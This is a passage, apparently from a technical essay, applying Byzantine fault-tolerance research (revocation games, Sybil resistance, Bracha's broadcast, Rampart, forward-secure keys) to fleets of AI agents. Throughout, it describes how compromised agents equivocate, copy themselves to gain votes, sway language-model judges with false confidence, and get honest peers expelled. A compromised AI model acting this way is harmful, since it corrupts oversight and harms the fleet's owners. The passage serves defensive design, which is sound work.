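An agent loses something by accusing another, so each may prefer to leave it to someone else. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, 2008) uses game theory to compare voting and suicide among self-interested members. In its example, cars exchange warnings by radio, and an attacker sends false ones, such as reports of ice on a clear road. A car that detects the attacker can abstain and lose nothing, vote and lose a small amount v, or sacrifice its current identity and lose 1. The cars act in turn, and each knows what the earlier ones did.

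If the attacker does a fixed amount of damage however long it stays, each car does best to leave the accusation to a later car. In simulations with this assumption, the cars removed no attackers, because the last cars had driven out of range before their turn.

If the damage grows by δ with every turn, waiting becomes expensive. A car should then vote if enough others remain to complete the vote and

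v + (r − 1)δ < 1

where r is the number of votes still required. The left side is the cost of voting plus the damage done while the other votes come in, and the right side is the cost of a sacrifice. With v = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the values in the simulation, voting is worthwhile if no more than ten votes are missing. With δ = 0.5, the limit is two. For a fleet, this means that the case for suicide is stronger when the suspect can order payments than when it can only read documentation.

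Raya and colleagues also calculate how many votes a group should require to expel a member. They minimise n + M/n, where n is the number of votes and M is the number of attackers. The first term represents the time it takes to vote, and the second is the number of honest members the attackers can expel. The minimum is at n = √M, so the formula gives three votes for nine attackers, far fewer than the ten needed to stop them from expelling anyone.

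The formula implies that an attacker can use its vote against only one victim. Without that limit, F and G could expel all five honest agents instead of one when the threshold is two. A fleet that wanted a low threshold would therefore have to limit how many agents each member can accuse.

A simulation of 303 cars in Manhattan, with 5% to 30% of them attackers, compared a fixed threshold of five votes, suicide, and RevoGame, an adaptive protocol that chooses between voting, suicide and abstention. Suicide removed attackers about as well as RevoGame but also removed many more honest cars. The five-vote threshold protected honest cars best when there were few attackers, but it took the longest and worked poorly when there were many.

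RevoGame usually required only one vote, so one car could remove another by accusing it, with little loss to itself. This would be reckless in a fleet without a coordinator, but in Raya and colleagues' design a removal is local and temporary until a central authority reviews it, so a mistake doesn't permanently exclude an honest car. They also set the rate of false alarms at one message in 10,000, because a rate of 1% could have removed many honest cars. They didn't model attackers that choose strategically between voting, sacrifice and abstention. In a follow-up, *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues add incentives that they say guarantee the removal of even colluding attackers.

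The final removal message in the 2008 design would suit a fleet well. It contains all the signed votes, with the signatures compressed into one, so R could check the message itself and no central server would have to count the votes.

### Votes from copied agents

A voting threshold offers no protection if one attacker can cast enough votes to meet it. In a Sybil attack, which John Douceur described in 2002, an attacker joins a system under many identities. Douceur argued that no system can rule this out in practice unless some authority vouches for identities. Voting schemes usually leave the problem to another mechanism. Chan and colleagues, for example, assume that false identities are detected separately, but Tyler Moore showed that colluding devices could create many of them by reusing keys from the key scheme underlying Chan and colleagues' voting.

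An attacker may have to capture another device to gain another vote in a sensor network, but software agents are much easier to multiply. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) assume that an attacker can register valid identities and copy agents at negligible cost. They propose tying each agent's identity to its model, its behaviour, its key and a responsible person. A fleet could then give one vote to each owner instead of each agent. In the example, however, the repository's owner runs six agents and the supplier runs one, so each owner would have one vote and any dispute between them would end in a tie.

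Suppose G starts two copies of itself. If each copy inherits G's right to vote, the three together can meet a threshold of three votes. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* warns that giving every successor the original's full grant multiplies its weight in approvals as well as its budget. Under the paper's rules, a copy receives a share of its parent's authority, so G and its copies together could spend no more than G could alone. If the same principle applied to voting, they would share one vote. Whether supporters count as independent under the paper's rules depends on who controls them, since a single controller can run several agents under different names. An agent restored from an old version gets a new identity but does not regain authority it has used up or lost.

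These rules depend on a trusted ledger that puts all changes in one order, so the fleet would need a central coordinator to apply them in full. R could instead use a simpler rule that needs no ledger, accepting votes only from keys that the fleet's owner listed during setup and counting each key once. Copies that share G's key would then have one vote between them, and copies with new keys would have none. However, honest agents that joined later could not vote either.

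Restoring from a backup can also make an honest agent look guilty. Suppose D's disk fails after entry 40 of its PeerReview log, and D resumes from a backup that ends at entry 30. D logs its next message as entry 31 and signs a hash that doesn't match the one it signed for the original entry 31. The witnesses now have the same proof against D that they would have against an agent that deliberately kept two logs. Whenever D loses part of its log, its owner should therefore retire the old key and have the fleet admit D under a new one.

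### Language models as judges of their peers

Thresholds limit how many votes an attacker has, but not how much it influences other agents' votes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, accuracy collapsed after six honest agents exchanged answers with one adversary that always claimed full confidence. The experiment did not test expulsion, so it can't show how often agents would expel an honest peer.

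Agents should probably not discuss an accusation before they vote. If agent F confidently claims that agent D has leaked a password and agent C believes it, F has in effect cast two votes. Each agent could instead sign and send a hash of its vote combined with a random number, then reveal the vote and the number only after all the others have sent their hashes. The fleet should also ignore how sure each voter claims to be. Moore and colleagues suggest letting accusers state the probability that a suspect is malicious and combining these estimates, but a compromised agent would claim to be certain.

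Secret voting doesn't help if the attacker puts the same false report about D in a document that all the agents read. It therefore seems safer to let ordinary software expel agents on proof and to give the models' votes a weaker effect. Three votes might suspend D's permission to order payments until its owner reviews the case. The suspension would take effect without the owner, so the owner would not become a central coordinator. If the vote was mistaken, D would lose some working time but keep its membership.

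## Compromised agents that send conflicting messages

Agents can count votes or act on revocations together only if they all receive the same votes and revocations, and a compromised sender can prevent this. Suppose any member of the fleet can suspend another's permissions until the owner reviews the case. Agent F's job is to push a supplier's code to R and then pay for it through P. G, which is compromised, sends "revoke F" to A, B and R, but not to C, D, E or P. R refuses the code, but P pays for it anyway. A and B ignore F's messages, while C, D and E still act on them.

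G could also send P a second signed message with the same sequence number, stating that F keeps its permissions. Sending conflicting signed statements to different recipients is called equivocation.

*Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering* (Barbaraci and Cachin, 2026) distinguishes two properties that would prevent this damage. Consistency means that honest agents never accept different messages for the same slot, such as G's fifth message. Totality means that if one honest agent accepts a message, all of them eventually do. G's silence towards P breaks totality, and its second message breaks consistency.

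Honest agents may not notice either problem. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (Kleppmann and Howard, 2020) shows how vector clocks fail to detect equivocation. G writes two different messages with the same vector and sends one to A and the other to B. When A and B compare vectors, the counts match, so both conclude that they hold the same messages. Comparing the hashes of their latest messages instead would immediately reveal the difference.

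### Why tolerating two liars takes seven agents

Let n be the number of agents, f the largest number that may be Byzantine, and q the size of a quorum. Two requirements limit q:

- The compromised agents may all stay silent, so nobody can wait for more than n − f replies. Therefore q ≤ n − f.
- Any two quorums share at least 2q − n agents. At least one of these has to be honest, so 2q − n > f, which means q > (n + f)/2.

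A value of q can meet both requirements only if (n + f)/2 < n − f, which simplifies to n > 3f, or n ≥ 3f + 1.

With seven agents and f = 2, a quorum of five meets both requirements. With six agents and f = 2, a quorum would need at least five agents, but an honest agent can count on only four replies. If agents can fail only by crashing, n > 2f is enough.

The smallest case below the limit is a group of three agents, A, B and G, in which any two form a quorum. Suppose G tells A that it supports revoking F but tells B that it opposes this. A and G then form a quorum for revocation, while B and G form one against it. Both quorums can form because the only agent they share is G, which lied.

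### Bracha's broadcast with four agents

In *Asynchronous byzantine agreement protocols* (1987), Gabriel Bracha gave a protocol that provides both consistency and totality with the fewest possible agents. Suppose A, B, C and G use it, so n = 4 and f = 1:

1. The sender sends its message to everyone.
2. Each agent sends everyone an "echo" of the first message it receives for that slot, and ignores any other version.
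3. An agent sends everyone a "ready" message once it has matching echoes from three agents. It also does so if it has matching "ready" messages from two agents, even without enough echoes.
4. An agent delivers the message once it has matching "ready" messages from three agents.

Agents count their own messages too. *Order Fairness Evaluation of DAG-based ledgers* (2025) gives the general thresholds, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

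| Threshold | Formula | n = 4, f = 1 | n = 7, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoes before sending "ready" | ⌊(n + f)/2⌋ + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| "Ready" messages before joining in | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| "Ready" messages before delivery | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |

Suppose G is the sender and tries to get "revoke F" accepted by A and B but not by C:

| What G does | What the others do |
|---|---|
| Sends the message to A and B only | A and B echo it to everyone, so A, B and C each have two echoes |
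| Sends its own echo to A only | A now has three echoes and sends "ready" |
| Sends "ready" to B only | B has "ready" messages from A and G, so it sends its own |
| Nothing more | C has "ready" messages from A and B, so it sends its own, and A, B and C all deliver |

C delivers the message although G never sent C anything. B and C would each have had only one "ready" message if G had stopped after its echo to A, and no agent would have delivered the message.

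Two versions can't both collect three echoes, because any two sets of three echoing agents share at least two members, and at least one of those is honest and echoes only one version. Two "ready" messages include at least one from an honest agent, so G alone can't make honest agents send false "ready" messages. Three include at least two from honest agents, and those two will reach everyone and cause every honest agent to send "ready" too.

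If G had sent C a different version, that version could have collected echoes only from C and G, one fewer than it needed. *Half a Century of Distributed Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Consensus* (2024) describes the effect as a filter that leaves a Byzantine sender two options, to send the same message to every honest agent or to send nothing. The filter doesn't check whether the message is justified, so if the fleet's rules let G revoke F, Bracha's protocol delivers that revocation to every agent.

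*Dynamic Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (Guerraoui, Komatovic and colleagues, 2020) notes that a deterministic protocol can provide reliable broadcast, but not consensus, in a fully asynchronous system. Reliable broadcast is possible because it doesn't always require the agents to finish. If G sends one version to A and another to B, neither version may ever collect enough echoes, and the agents can wait forever without breaking any guarantee. If A is honest and announces a revocation, A, B and C supply the three echoes needed, so G can't stop the broadcast by staying silent.

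The protocol requires many messages in large groups. With seven agents, one broadcast takes 90 messages (6 from the sender, then 42 echoes and 42 "ready" messages). With a thousand agents, it takes about two million. *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026) cites a proof by Dolev and Reischuk that every deterministic protocol needs a number of messages proportional to the square of the number of agents in the worst case.

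Designers have had more success reducing the delay. *Optimistic Reliable Broadcast in Three Steps* (2026) includes a simple variant of Bracha's protocol that lets agents deliver on echoes alone if they receive enough of them. In a fleet of seven, an agent needs matching echoes from five of the six agents other than the sender. An honest agent's revocation then takes two steps instead of three if at most one agent is faulty.

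### What signatures change

Bracha's protocol needs no signatures. An agent only has to know which peer sent it each message. Signatures allow a shorter protocol because an agent can pass on signed votes as evidence. *BFT Broadcast*, a set of notes on such protocols, describes a version in which each agent signs a vote for the first proposal it receives. An agent that collects n − f votes for the same proposal forwards those votes to everyone and then accepts the proposal.

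In a fleet of seven with two compromised agents, this takes five votes. R and P can check the five signatures themselves, so they don't have to vote. If agents accepted a proposal without forwarding the votes, they would keep consistency but lose totality.

Signatures don't change the minimum of 3f + 1 agents that this kind of protocol needs to tolerate f compromised agents in an asynchronous system. Suppose a fleet has four honest agents, A, B, C and D, and two compromised agents, F and G, which makes it one agent short of the minimum. No agent can wait for more than four votes, because F and G might never vote. If A and B vote for one version and C and D vote for a conflicting one, F and G can sign votes for both, giving each version four votes with genuine signatures.

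Signatures help much more if message delays have a known limit. Kshemkalyani and Misra, in *Deterministic Causal Order under Byzantine Sybil Tolerance*, use a 1983 protocol by Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong that tolerates any number of compromised agents, f, smaller than the total number of agents. It runs for f + 1 rounds, so two compromised agents require three rounds. Agents add their signatures to a message as they pass it on, and a message that first arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 of them. At least one of those signatures comes from an honest agent, which has already sent the message to everyone. The honest agents therefore all see the same versions, and if there is more than one, they can reject them all.

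Kshemkalyani and Misra also propose a simple method for asynchronous systems, in which every agent forwards each signed message the first time it sees it. They write that this meets the requirements of reliable broadcast for any f < n and prevents equivocation. The second claim seems too strong, because their definition requires that a message accepted by one honest agent reach all the others but doesn't rule out two messages in the same slot. If G signs both "revoke F" and "F keeps its permissions", forwarding brings both to everyone. The fleet then has proof that G equivocated, but R may already have acted on the first message when the second arrives.

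### Causal order when senders lie about what they have seen

Causal broadcast relies on each sender to report which messages it had received before it wrote a new one. A compromised agent can add false entries to this history or leave true ones out. Misra and Kshemkalyani's *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Causal Ordering* (2021) showed that existing methods for ordering private messages between two agents fail under such attacks. Their *Byzantine-Tolerant Causal Ordering for Unicasts, Multicasts, and Broadcasts* (2024) identified which guarantees still hold.

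A false entry in a message's history can block honest messages. Suppose G sends B a private message and claims that it depends on an earlier private message from A to C, which A never sent. B can't check this, so it copies the entry into the history of its own next message to C. C then waits for a message that doesn't exist and never delivers B's. C could ask A, but in an asynchronous system it can't tell when to stop waiting for a reply.

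Broadcasting every message to the whole fleet with Bracha's protocol solves this problem. If G's message refers to one from A, B can hold G's message until A's arrives. A genuine message will arrive eventually, and if G invented it, only G's message stays on hold. To allow the same check on a private message to C, A encrypts the message, signs it and sends the encrypted version to the whole fleet, so B can confirm that it exists without being able to read it.

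Omissions are harder to deal with. Suppose A broadcasts "revoke G". G reads the notice, then broadcasts "revoke A" with a history that doesn't mention it. D needs to know whether G was retaliating, because causal order would then require it to deliver A's notice first. Two runs are possible:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What G does | Reads A's notice, then sends "revoke A" | Sends "revoke A" without having received anything from A |
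| What D receives first | "Revoke A", with no mention of a notice | The same message |
| What D should do | Wait for A's notice | Deliver the message |

Reading the notice and sending the reply both happen inside G, so nobody else can observe their order. D can't protect itself by waiting, because it doesn't know whether there is a message to wait for, or which one. It has to deliver G's message at some point in run 2, so it does the same in run 1. If the network delays A's notice until after that point, D delivers the messages in the wrong order. Signatures don't help, because they can't show what G left out.

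Misra and Kshemkalyani also give a longer proof that uses consensus. An algorithm that always ordered messages correctly would have to identify the lying agents, and the agents could then use it to reach consensus, which the 1985 theorem rules out. The hidden-receipt argument is more informative because it would still apply if consensus were possible.

They therefore define two levels of safety. Strong safety requires two messages to be delivered in the right order whenever a chain of influence links them. Weak safety requires this only when all the agents along at least one such chain were honest. If A's notice reaches B and B then posts a new password, weak safety still ensures that F delivers the notice before the password, because G cannot remove the notice from B's history.

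The table combines the 2024 results with Kshemkalyani and Misra's later extension of them to larger numbers of Byzantine agents. Multicast means sending a message to a chosen group, and unicast means sending it to one recipient.

| Setting | Weak safety | Strong safety | Honest agents' messages always get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous broadcast without cryptography | Yes | No | Only if f < n/3 |
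| Asynchronous multicast or unicast without cryptography | Yes | No | No |
| Any of the three, asynchronous, with cryptography | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any of the three, synchronous, without cryptography | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any of the three, synchronous, with cryptography | Yes | If f < n/2 | Yes |

Weak safety has a practical drawback, which Kshemkalyani and Misra acknowledge. An agent usually can't tell whether a chain contained only honest agents, so it doesn't know which of its messages have the guarantee.

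Threshold encryption makes strong safety possible in the last row. Several agents have to cooperate to decrypt a message, so G can't react to a notice that it can't yet read.

Barbaraci and Cachin apply a similar idea to asynchronous systems with f < n/3. In their protocol, A sends out its notice in sealed form, identified by a label. The agents run the echo and ready rounds on the label alone, then queue it. They open the notice only after enough of them have queued it.

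In a fleet of seven with two compromised agents, at least three of the five honest agents must have queued A's notice before G can read it. Any reply from G then needs five echoes, at least three of them from honest agents. Any two groups of three drawn from the five honest agents overlap, so at least one echo comes from an agent that had already queued the notice. Each echo lists the labels its sender has queued, and recipients don't count the echo until they have queued those labels too. Recipients therefore deliver A's notice before G's reply.

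This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because Barbaraci and Cachin define causal order by what honest agents observe instead of by events inside G. Their protocol would stop G from learning of its revocation early and answering first. But it adds two rounds of messages to Bracha's three, and R can't tell whom to refuse until all five finish. If G is already issuing payment orders, the added delay probably outweighs the protection.

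### Rules that survive any number of liars

All the quorum protocols fail if too many agents are compromised. Kleppmann and Howard asked what a group can still guarantee if only A and B are honest and the other five are not. Their answer uses a hash graph. When A and B connect, they bring their copies into line:

1. Each sends the hashes of its latest messages.
2. Each requests any message whose hash it doesn't recognise, then any missing predecessors of that message, until there are no gaps.
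3. Each checks the signatures and delivers the new messages, with predecessors first.

If G offers A a hash that matches no message, A never completes its exchange with G and delivers nothing from it, but A's exchange with B continues as normal.

In a test with four replicas, an improved version averaged 1.03 round trips per exchange. It sent about one kilobyte more than an ideal method that transmits only the new messages. All four replicas were honest, so the test didn't measure how much extra work an attacker could cause.

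The method requires a network path between A and B that runs only through honest agents. If all messages between A and B have to pass through G, G can block those messages forever.

Kleppmann and Howard's guarantee, Byzantine eventual consistency, also requires every honest copy to obey the application's rules at all times. Not every rule allows this. Let S be the current state and let u and v be changes that two agents may make at the same time. Write I(S) for "state S obeys the rule", and S + u for the state after change u. A rule is safe without coordination, or invariant confluent, if for all such states and changes

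I(S) ∧ I(S + u) ∧ I(S + v) ⟹ I(S + u + v)

If two changes each keep to the rule alone, they must also keep to it together. Adding money to a budget passes this test for the rule that the budget must not fall below zero. Spending fails it, because two payments of £60 from a budget of £100 are each acceptable alone but together take the budget below zero.

Kleppmann and Howard prove that a system can provide their guarantee with any number of Byzantine members if and only if all the changes made by honest members pass the test. They show that passing is sufficient by giving an algorithm. To see why it's also necessary, suppose A makes change u and B makes change v, which together break the rule. The network delays all messages between A and B, and the other five agents hide A's change from B and B's change from A. Neither A nor B can wait for the other, because the other might have crashed,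 so both changes become final. When the link recovers, A and B must accept each other's changes, which breaks the rule.

The rule that the fleet accepts no action by a revoked agent fails the test. Let u be A's revocation of F and v be R's acceptance of a push from F. The state after u alone obeys the rule because it contains no accepted push, and the state after v alone obeys it because it contains no revocation. The state after both contains an accepted push by a revoked agent, which the rule forbids.

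Kleppmann and Howard's list of common database rules includes one closely related to revocation, though they don't discuss revocation itself. If every order in a database must refer to an existing customer, deleting a customer isn't safe, because someone else may be adding an order for that customer at the same time.

Two weaker rules pass the test:

- **No accepted action names the agent's revocation among its direct or indirect predecessors.** An action's predecessors never change, so combining two copies can't break this rule. But F can get around it by backdating its push.
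- **The list of valid actions omits any that conflict with a known revocation.** Each agent recalculates the list whenever it learns of another change. The list always obeys the rule, but a push may disappear from it later.

The second rule suits code changes, which R can reverse, but payments still need a quorum's approval for the original rule to hold.

### Which revocations can travel by gossip

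Gossip is enough to spread a revocation, without Bracha's protocol, if an agent can safely receive the revocation late, twice or alongside a contradictory message. The revocation must be signed, and everyone who has it must pass it on.

| Message | What conflicting or partial delivery could do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws its own grant to G | Delay the refusal until someone forwards the notice | Signed gossip |
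| Two contradictory statements signed by G | Delay G's removal, but the pair still proves G's guilt | Signed gossip |
| Five signed votes to expel G | Delay the expulsion, but anyone can check the votes | Signed gossip |
| A suicide note, which removes both its sender and one other agent | Remove A in one part of the fleet and B in another | Reliable broadcast |
| An owner's list of all authorised agents | Give R and P different lists | Reliable broadcast |
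| Rival membership lists from different senders | Create two fleets | Consensus |

The first row works only if withdrawals are permanent. If a compromised A signs both a withdrawal and a denial that it made one, R and P should treat the withdrawal as final. To restore G's access, someone would have to issue a new grant with a new identifier.

R and P also need enough contacts that at least one is honest. If up to two agents may be compromised, R should exchange notices with at least three others. The honest contact must also be connected to the rest of the fleet through honest agents.

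Consensus is necessary in the last row because reliable broadcast prevents one sender from giving recipients different versions of its message but doesn't choose between messages from different senders.

Some messages combine a revocation with a new grant, and agents should treat the two parts differently. Suppose D's owner replaces a stolen key and announces the new one. R should refuse the old key as soon as it sees a signed notice, but it should accept the new key only after five agents have signed votes for it. If a network partition blocks those votes, D can't work until the link is restored, but R won't accept a key that the rest of the fleet has never seen.

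## Changing the membership when some members are compromised

The fleet needs consensus to replace view 1 with a single view 2, and must reach it while G is still a member. G can vote, lie about what it has received, and try to get honest agents expelled first.

### How Rampart removes a member

Michael Reiter developed a protocol for this as part of Rampart, a toolkit for building services that keep working after an attacker takes over some of their servers. The protocol, described in *A secure group membership protocol* (Reiter, 1996), guarantees that correct members control changes to the group and all see the same changes, provided that fewer than a third of the members of each view are faulty.

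Suppose F and G are both compromised, and A, B and C have noticed what G is doing. Two descriptions of Rampart, Reiter (1994), in *Secure Agreement Protocols*, and Subraveti, Tanaraksiritavorn and Mishra, in *Flexible Intrusion Tolerant Group Membership Protocol*, give the outline of a removal:

1. A, B and C each request the removal of G. An honest agent repeats its request in every later view until either it or G has left.
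2. The protocol starts once a third of the members have asked, which means three out of seven.
3. One member acts as manager and suggests view 2, which contains everyone except G.
4. The members carry out a three-phase commit. In general terms, the manager asks them to accept the suggestion, then confirms that enough of them have accepted, and only then tells them to install the view. If the manager disappears, the middle phase helps the others work out whether anyone may already have installed view 2.
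5. The honest members install view 2. To remove F as well, they start again, because each view differs from the last by one member.

F and G can't start a removal by themselves, because they can make only two requests, or block one, because the five honest agents are enough for a quorum. If the attacker also controlled E, the three could start a removal, and the four remaining honest agents would be one short of a quorum. Bracha's broadcast has the same limit, n ≥ 3f + 1.

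Reiter also let honest agents delay admissions. Removing G takes three requests in a group of seven but four in a group of ten, so repeatedly admitting new members could keep G in place. Under his rule, nobody can join during a view unless at least one honest member has allowed it.

Rampart's multicast protocol uses signatures to keep the number of messages low. In a group of seven agents, the sender collects signed echoes from five and forwards them to everyone, which takes 18 messages, compared with 90 for Bracha's broadcast. Changing the membership was slow on the workstations of the time. *The Rampart Toolkit for Building High-Integrity Services* (Reiter, 1995) reports about 200 milliseconds for a group of four, most of it spent on cryptography.

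The 1985 impossibility theorem still applies, so Rampart can't guarantee that a change of view will finish. To finish, the change needs an honest member that more than two-thirds of the group can reach for long enough without asking to remove it. To avoid waiting forever for silent members, the others treat them as corrupt and remove them. Reiter acknowledges that an attacker who delays messages between honest agents can make one of them look unreachable. If the attacker delays D's messages until C asks for D's removal, F and G can add their own requests, and the fleet expels an honest agent.

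### The arithmetic of expulsion

Wrongly expelling an agent loses its work and can also reduce the number of compromised members that the view can tolerate, because that number depends on the view's size.

| Members | Compromised members tolerated | Smallest safe quorum | Requests needed to start a removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
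| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

If the fleet removes G, the six remaining agents include one compromised member, F, which is within the limit. If it removes D instead, the six include both F and G, which exceeds the limit by one.

With quorums of four, F and G could then create two rival views. They could join A and B in signing a list that omits C, and join C and E in signing a list that omits A. Each list would have four signatures, so R might accept one and P the other.

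Rampart's formula gives a quorum of five for a group of six, which prevents this split. Any two groups of five share four members, and at least two of those are honest. But there are only four honest agents, so F and G can block any decision by staying silent. They can also expel more honest agents, because two requests now start a removal. If the honest agents follow the rules, they will help carry out every removal that F and G request, until only F and G are left. One mistaken request from C, added to theirs, could therefore lead to the removal of all five honest members.

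A view of n members, b of them compromised, is sound if 3b < n. Removing a compromised member always preserves this, while removing an honest one preserves it only if 3b < n − 1. With two compromised agents, a fleet of seven is sound but would need an eighth, honest member to stay sound after removing an honest one by mistake.

Voluntary departures have the same effect as mistaken expulsions. If the supplier's contract ends and C leaves while F and G remain undetected, the guarantee no longer holds. The fleet should therefore admit a replacement for C before C leaves. But if the replacement is also compromised, three of the fleet's eight members will be compromised, which is still too many.

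Suspension is a less drastic alternative. Subraveti and colleagues found that a third of a group takes much longer to suspect a compromised member than the first member does. In their protocol, a member that suspects another can have it suspended if the current leader agrees. The rest ignore the suspended member's messages while they gather evidence, and the leader reinstates it if they don't find enough. A compromised leader could agree to a false suspension, and since the leadership rotates, F and G would each lead in turn.

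If the fleet suspended D but still counted it as a member, the quorum would stay at five and no rival lists could form. Only four honest agents would be active, so F and G could block decisions until D returned. That delay is easier to recover from than a wrongful expulsion.

### Keys that outlive their view

R can follow membership changes by checking a chain of signatures. It accepts view 2 if five members of view 1 have signed it, then view 3 if a quorum of view 2 has signed it, and so on. This lets R catch up after an absence, but the chain depends on the keys of agents that may have left long ago.

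Suppose R goes offline while view 1 is current. Over the next year the fleet replaces all seven original agents, one at a time, and nobody guards the old machines. An attacker recovers five of the old keys from discarded disks and signs a false view 2 that lists its own agents. When R returns, the attacker reaches it first. The false view has five valid signatures from members of view 1, just like the true one.

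The attack works even if the fleet never had more than two compromised members at a time. If R receives both versions, it can detect that someone has cheated but can't tell which version is genuine. Dates don't help, because anyone who holds the old keys can sign any date. Blockchain researchers call a similar problem a long-range attack.

*Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (Kuznetsov and Tonkikh, 2020) calls this the "I still work here" attack and prevents it with forward-secure signatures. An agent's public key stays the same while its secret key changes. Each signature carries a number, and the secret key for number 2 can be computed from the key for number 1, but not the reverse. Once an agent has moved to key 2 and erased key 1, neither it nor an attacker who later takes it over can sign anything with number 1.

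Using the view number as the key number, the fleet changes its keys as follows:

1. The agents spread the signed history of views, now including view 2, by reliable broadcast.
2. Each agent that receives the history computes key 2 and erases key 1.
3. View 2 comes into force only after a quorum of view 1, here five agents, has confirmed that it has done this.

Two of the five may be lying, so at least three keys are gone. At most four remain, which is too few to produce the five signatures a false view needs. If R comes back and asks the old members for current information, it gets too few valid answers and has to wait until it hears of the new view. Until then, R can't check new requests, but the attacker can't deceive it.

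The method fails if copies of the erased keys survive elsewhere. An honest agent whose nightly backup includes key 1 hasn't destroyed it, so the fleet should exclude signing keys from its backups.

A subtler attack exploits a slow reader. Take a group of four, A, B, C and G, in which any three form a quorum. A, C and G have stored a revocation of F, but B has not yet received it. R asks all four whether F is still authorised:

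1. B says yes because it doesn't know about the revocation, and G says yes because it is lying. R's question to A is delayed.
2. The group moves to a new view. B and C erase their old keys, but A has not yet done so.
3. The attacker takes over A, which now also says yes.

R has three valid signatures on a wrong answer. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh therefore require a second round, in which R sends the answers back and collects a quorum of confirmations signed with the same key number. B and C can no longer sign with that number, so R gets at most two confirmations and has to ask the new view instead.

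### Combining changes without consensus

Kuznetsov and Tonkikh's design doesn't need consensus, because it merges competing changes instead of choosing between them. It uses lattice agreement, in which each participant's result includes its own proposal and, for any two results, one contains the other. If B proposes removing G while C proposes removing E, some agents may see a view with only G removed before they see one with both removed. If one agent sees a view with only G removed, no other agent can see a view with only E removed.

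DynaStore also merges changes, but it assumes that members fail only by crashing. Here, a quorum signs every result, so a compromised agent can't invent one. As in DynaStore, a removed agent can't return under the same identifier, and progress depends on membership requests eventually stopping.

Without consensus, agents can't agree on a full list of the views under consideration, so they can't make sure that keys have been erased in every superseded view. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh focus on views that have been the newest in some signed history. Any longer history must include these views, so no agent can skip them. The protocol makes a quorum in each of these views erase its keys before a later view takes effect, and honest agents accept results only from these views.

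Merging has a drawback when one of the proposals is malicious. Suppose A proposes removing G while F proposes removing D. The fleet could end up without G, without D, or without both, and the design requires each of these memberships to be sound until a later view replaces it. Removing only D isn't sound, because F and G would remain among six members, so a check has to reject F's proposal before merging starts. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh suggest requiring signatures from a quorum of members or from a quorum of administrators chosen in advance. The administrators would not have to be a single authority, but their keys would need the same protection as the agents' own.

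### Broadcast or a common order

Guerraoui and colleagues solved a narrower problem in 2020. Their dynamic Byzantine reliable broadcast lets members join and leave a group even when message delays have no upper limit. If one correct member delivers a message, so does every correct member that has not asked to leave. This would suit suicide notes and owners' lists of authorised agents. However, the guarantee about leaving covers only members that ask to leave, and G has no reason to ask.

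Duan and Zhang (2022), in *Foundations of Dynamic BFT*, added membership changes to a stronger kind of protocol, which puts all requests in one order and tolerates Byzantine faults. They found protocols designed for a fixed membership hard to extend and proposed several security definitions for changing memberships. Their protocol, Dyno, assumes partial synchrony, and they report that it handles membership changes without losing performance. Hydra, a later protocol by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (not the designers of VERA), aims for the same properties with weaker assumptions and uses temporary memberships during a change.

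| Design | Timing | What honest members agree on | Weak point for a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rampart | No limit on delays, but silent members lose their place | One sequence of views | Delayed messages can get an honest agent expelled |
| Kuznetsov and Tonkikh | No limit on delays | Views and data that can be merged | Every combination of pending changes has to be sound |
| Guerraoui and colleagues | No limit on delays | The content of each broadcast | Two senders' messages have no common order |
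| Dyno | Partial synchrony | One order for all requests | Progress can stop while delays are unbounded |

The fleet must agree on the order of payments from a shared budget, so it needs something like Dyno for them, but it can still spread withdrawals of grants by signed gossip.

### Fleets whose members come and go

The designs above all use a list of members and need most of them to respond. That is awkward for a fleet that starts agents when there is work and stops them afterwards. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023), in *Permissionless Consensus*, distinguish three settings by what a protocol knows about its participants:

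- **Fully permissionless:** it knows nothing about who is taking part. Researchers usually place proof-of-work systems here, in which participants compete by spending computing power.
- **Dynamically available:** it has a changing list of identifiers, but only some of them may be active.
- **Quasi-permissionless:** it has such a list, and everyone on it is active.

To resist Sybil attacks, open systems weight participants by a resource such as computing power or money locked up as a stake. According to *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), the dynamically available setting assumes little about which participants are active. If any honest participant has a stake, at least one honest participant with a stake must be active.

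Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that protocols can guarantee less at each step towards openness. In the fully permissionless setting, every deterministic protocol for Byzantine agreement (consensus despite Byzantine members) has a run in which honest participants never finish. This holds even if messages arrive within a known time and the Byzantine participants are severely limited in size. In the dynamically available setting, no protocol can solve Byzantine agreement under partial synchrony. In the quasi-permissionless setting, a protocol can solve it if the Byzantine participants are not too large.

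Inactive members are an obstacle for the same reason as crashed ones. If A, B and C hear nothing from the other four, they can't tell whether those four are switched off or are on the other side of a partition, making a different decision.

A known limit on delays would let them tell the two cases apart, but would slow them down. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden show that, in the dynamically available setting, a protocol that orders requests can't be both reliable and optimistically responsive, even without Byzantine participants. An optimistically responsive protocol finishes as fast as the network allows when conditions are good. A revocation that needed a common order would therefore have to allow for the worst-case delay, even on a fast network.

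*On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (Neu, Nieto and Ren, 2025) describes an addition that lets any dynamically available protocol change its membership. The addition is simplest and fastest when membership changes are rare and nobody tries to spend the same money twice.

A fleet can stay closer to the quasi-permissionless setting by removing agents from the list of voters before switching them off. But it can then tolerate fewer compromised members. If two of seven agents are off the list, the remaining five can tolerate only one compromised member.

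### When agents fail together

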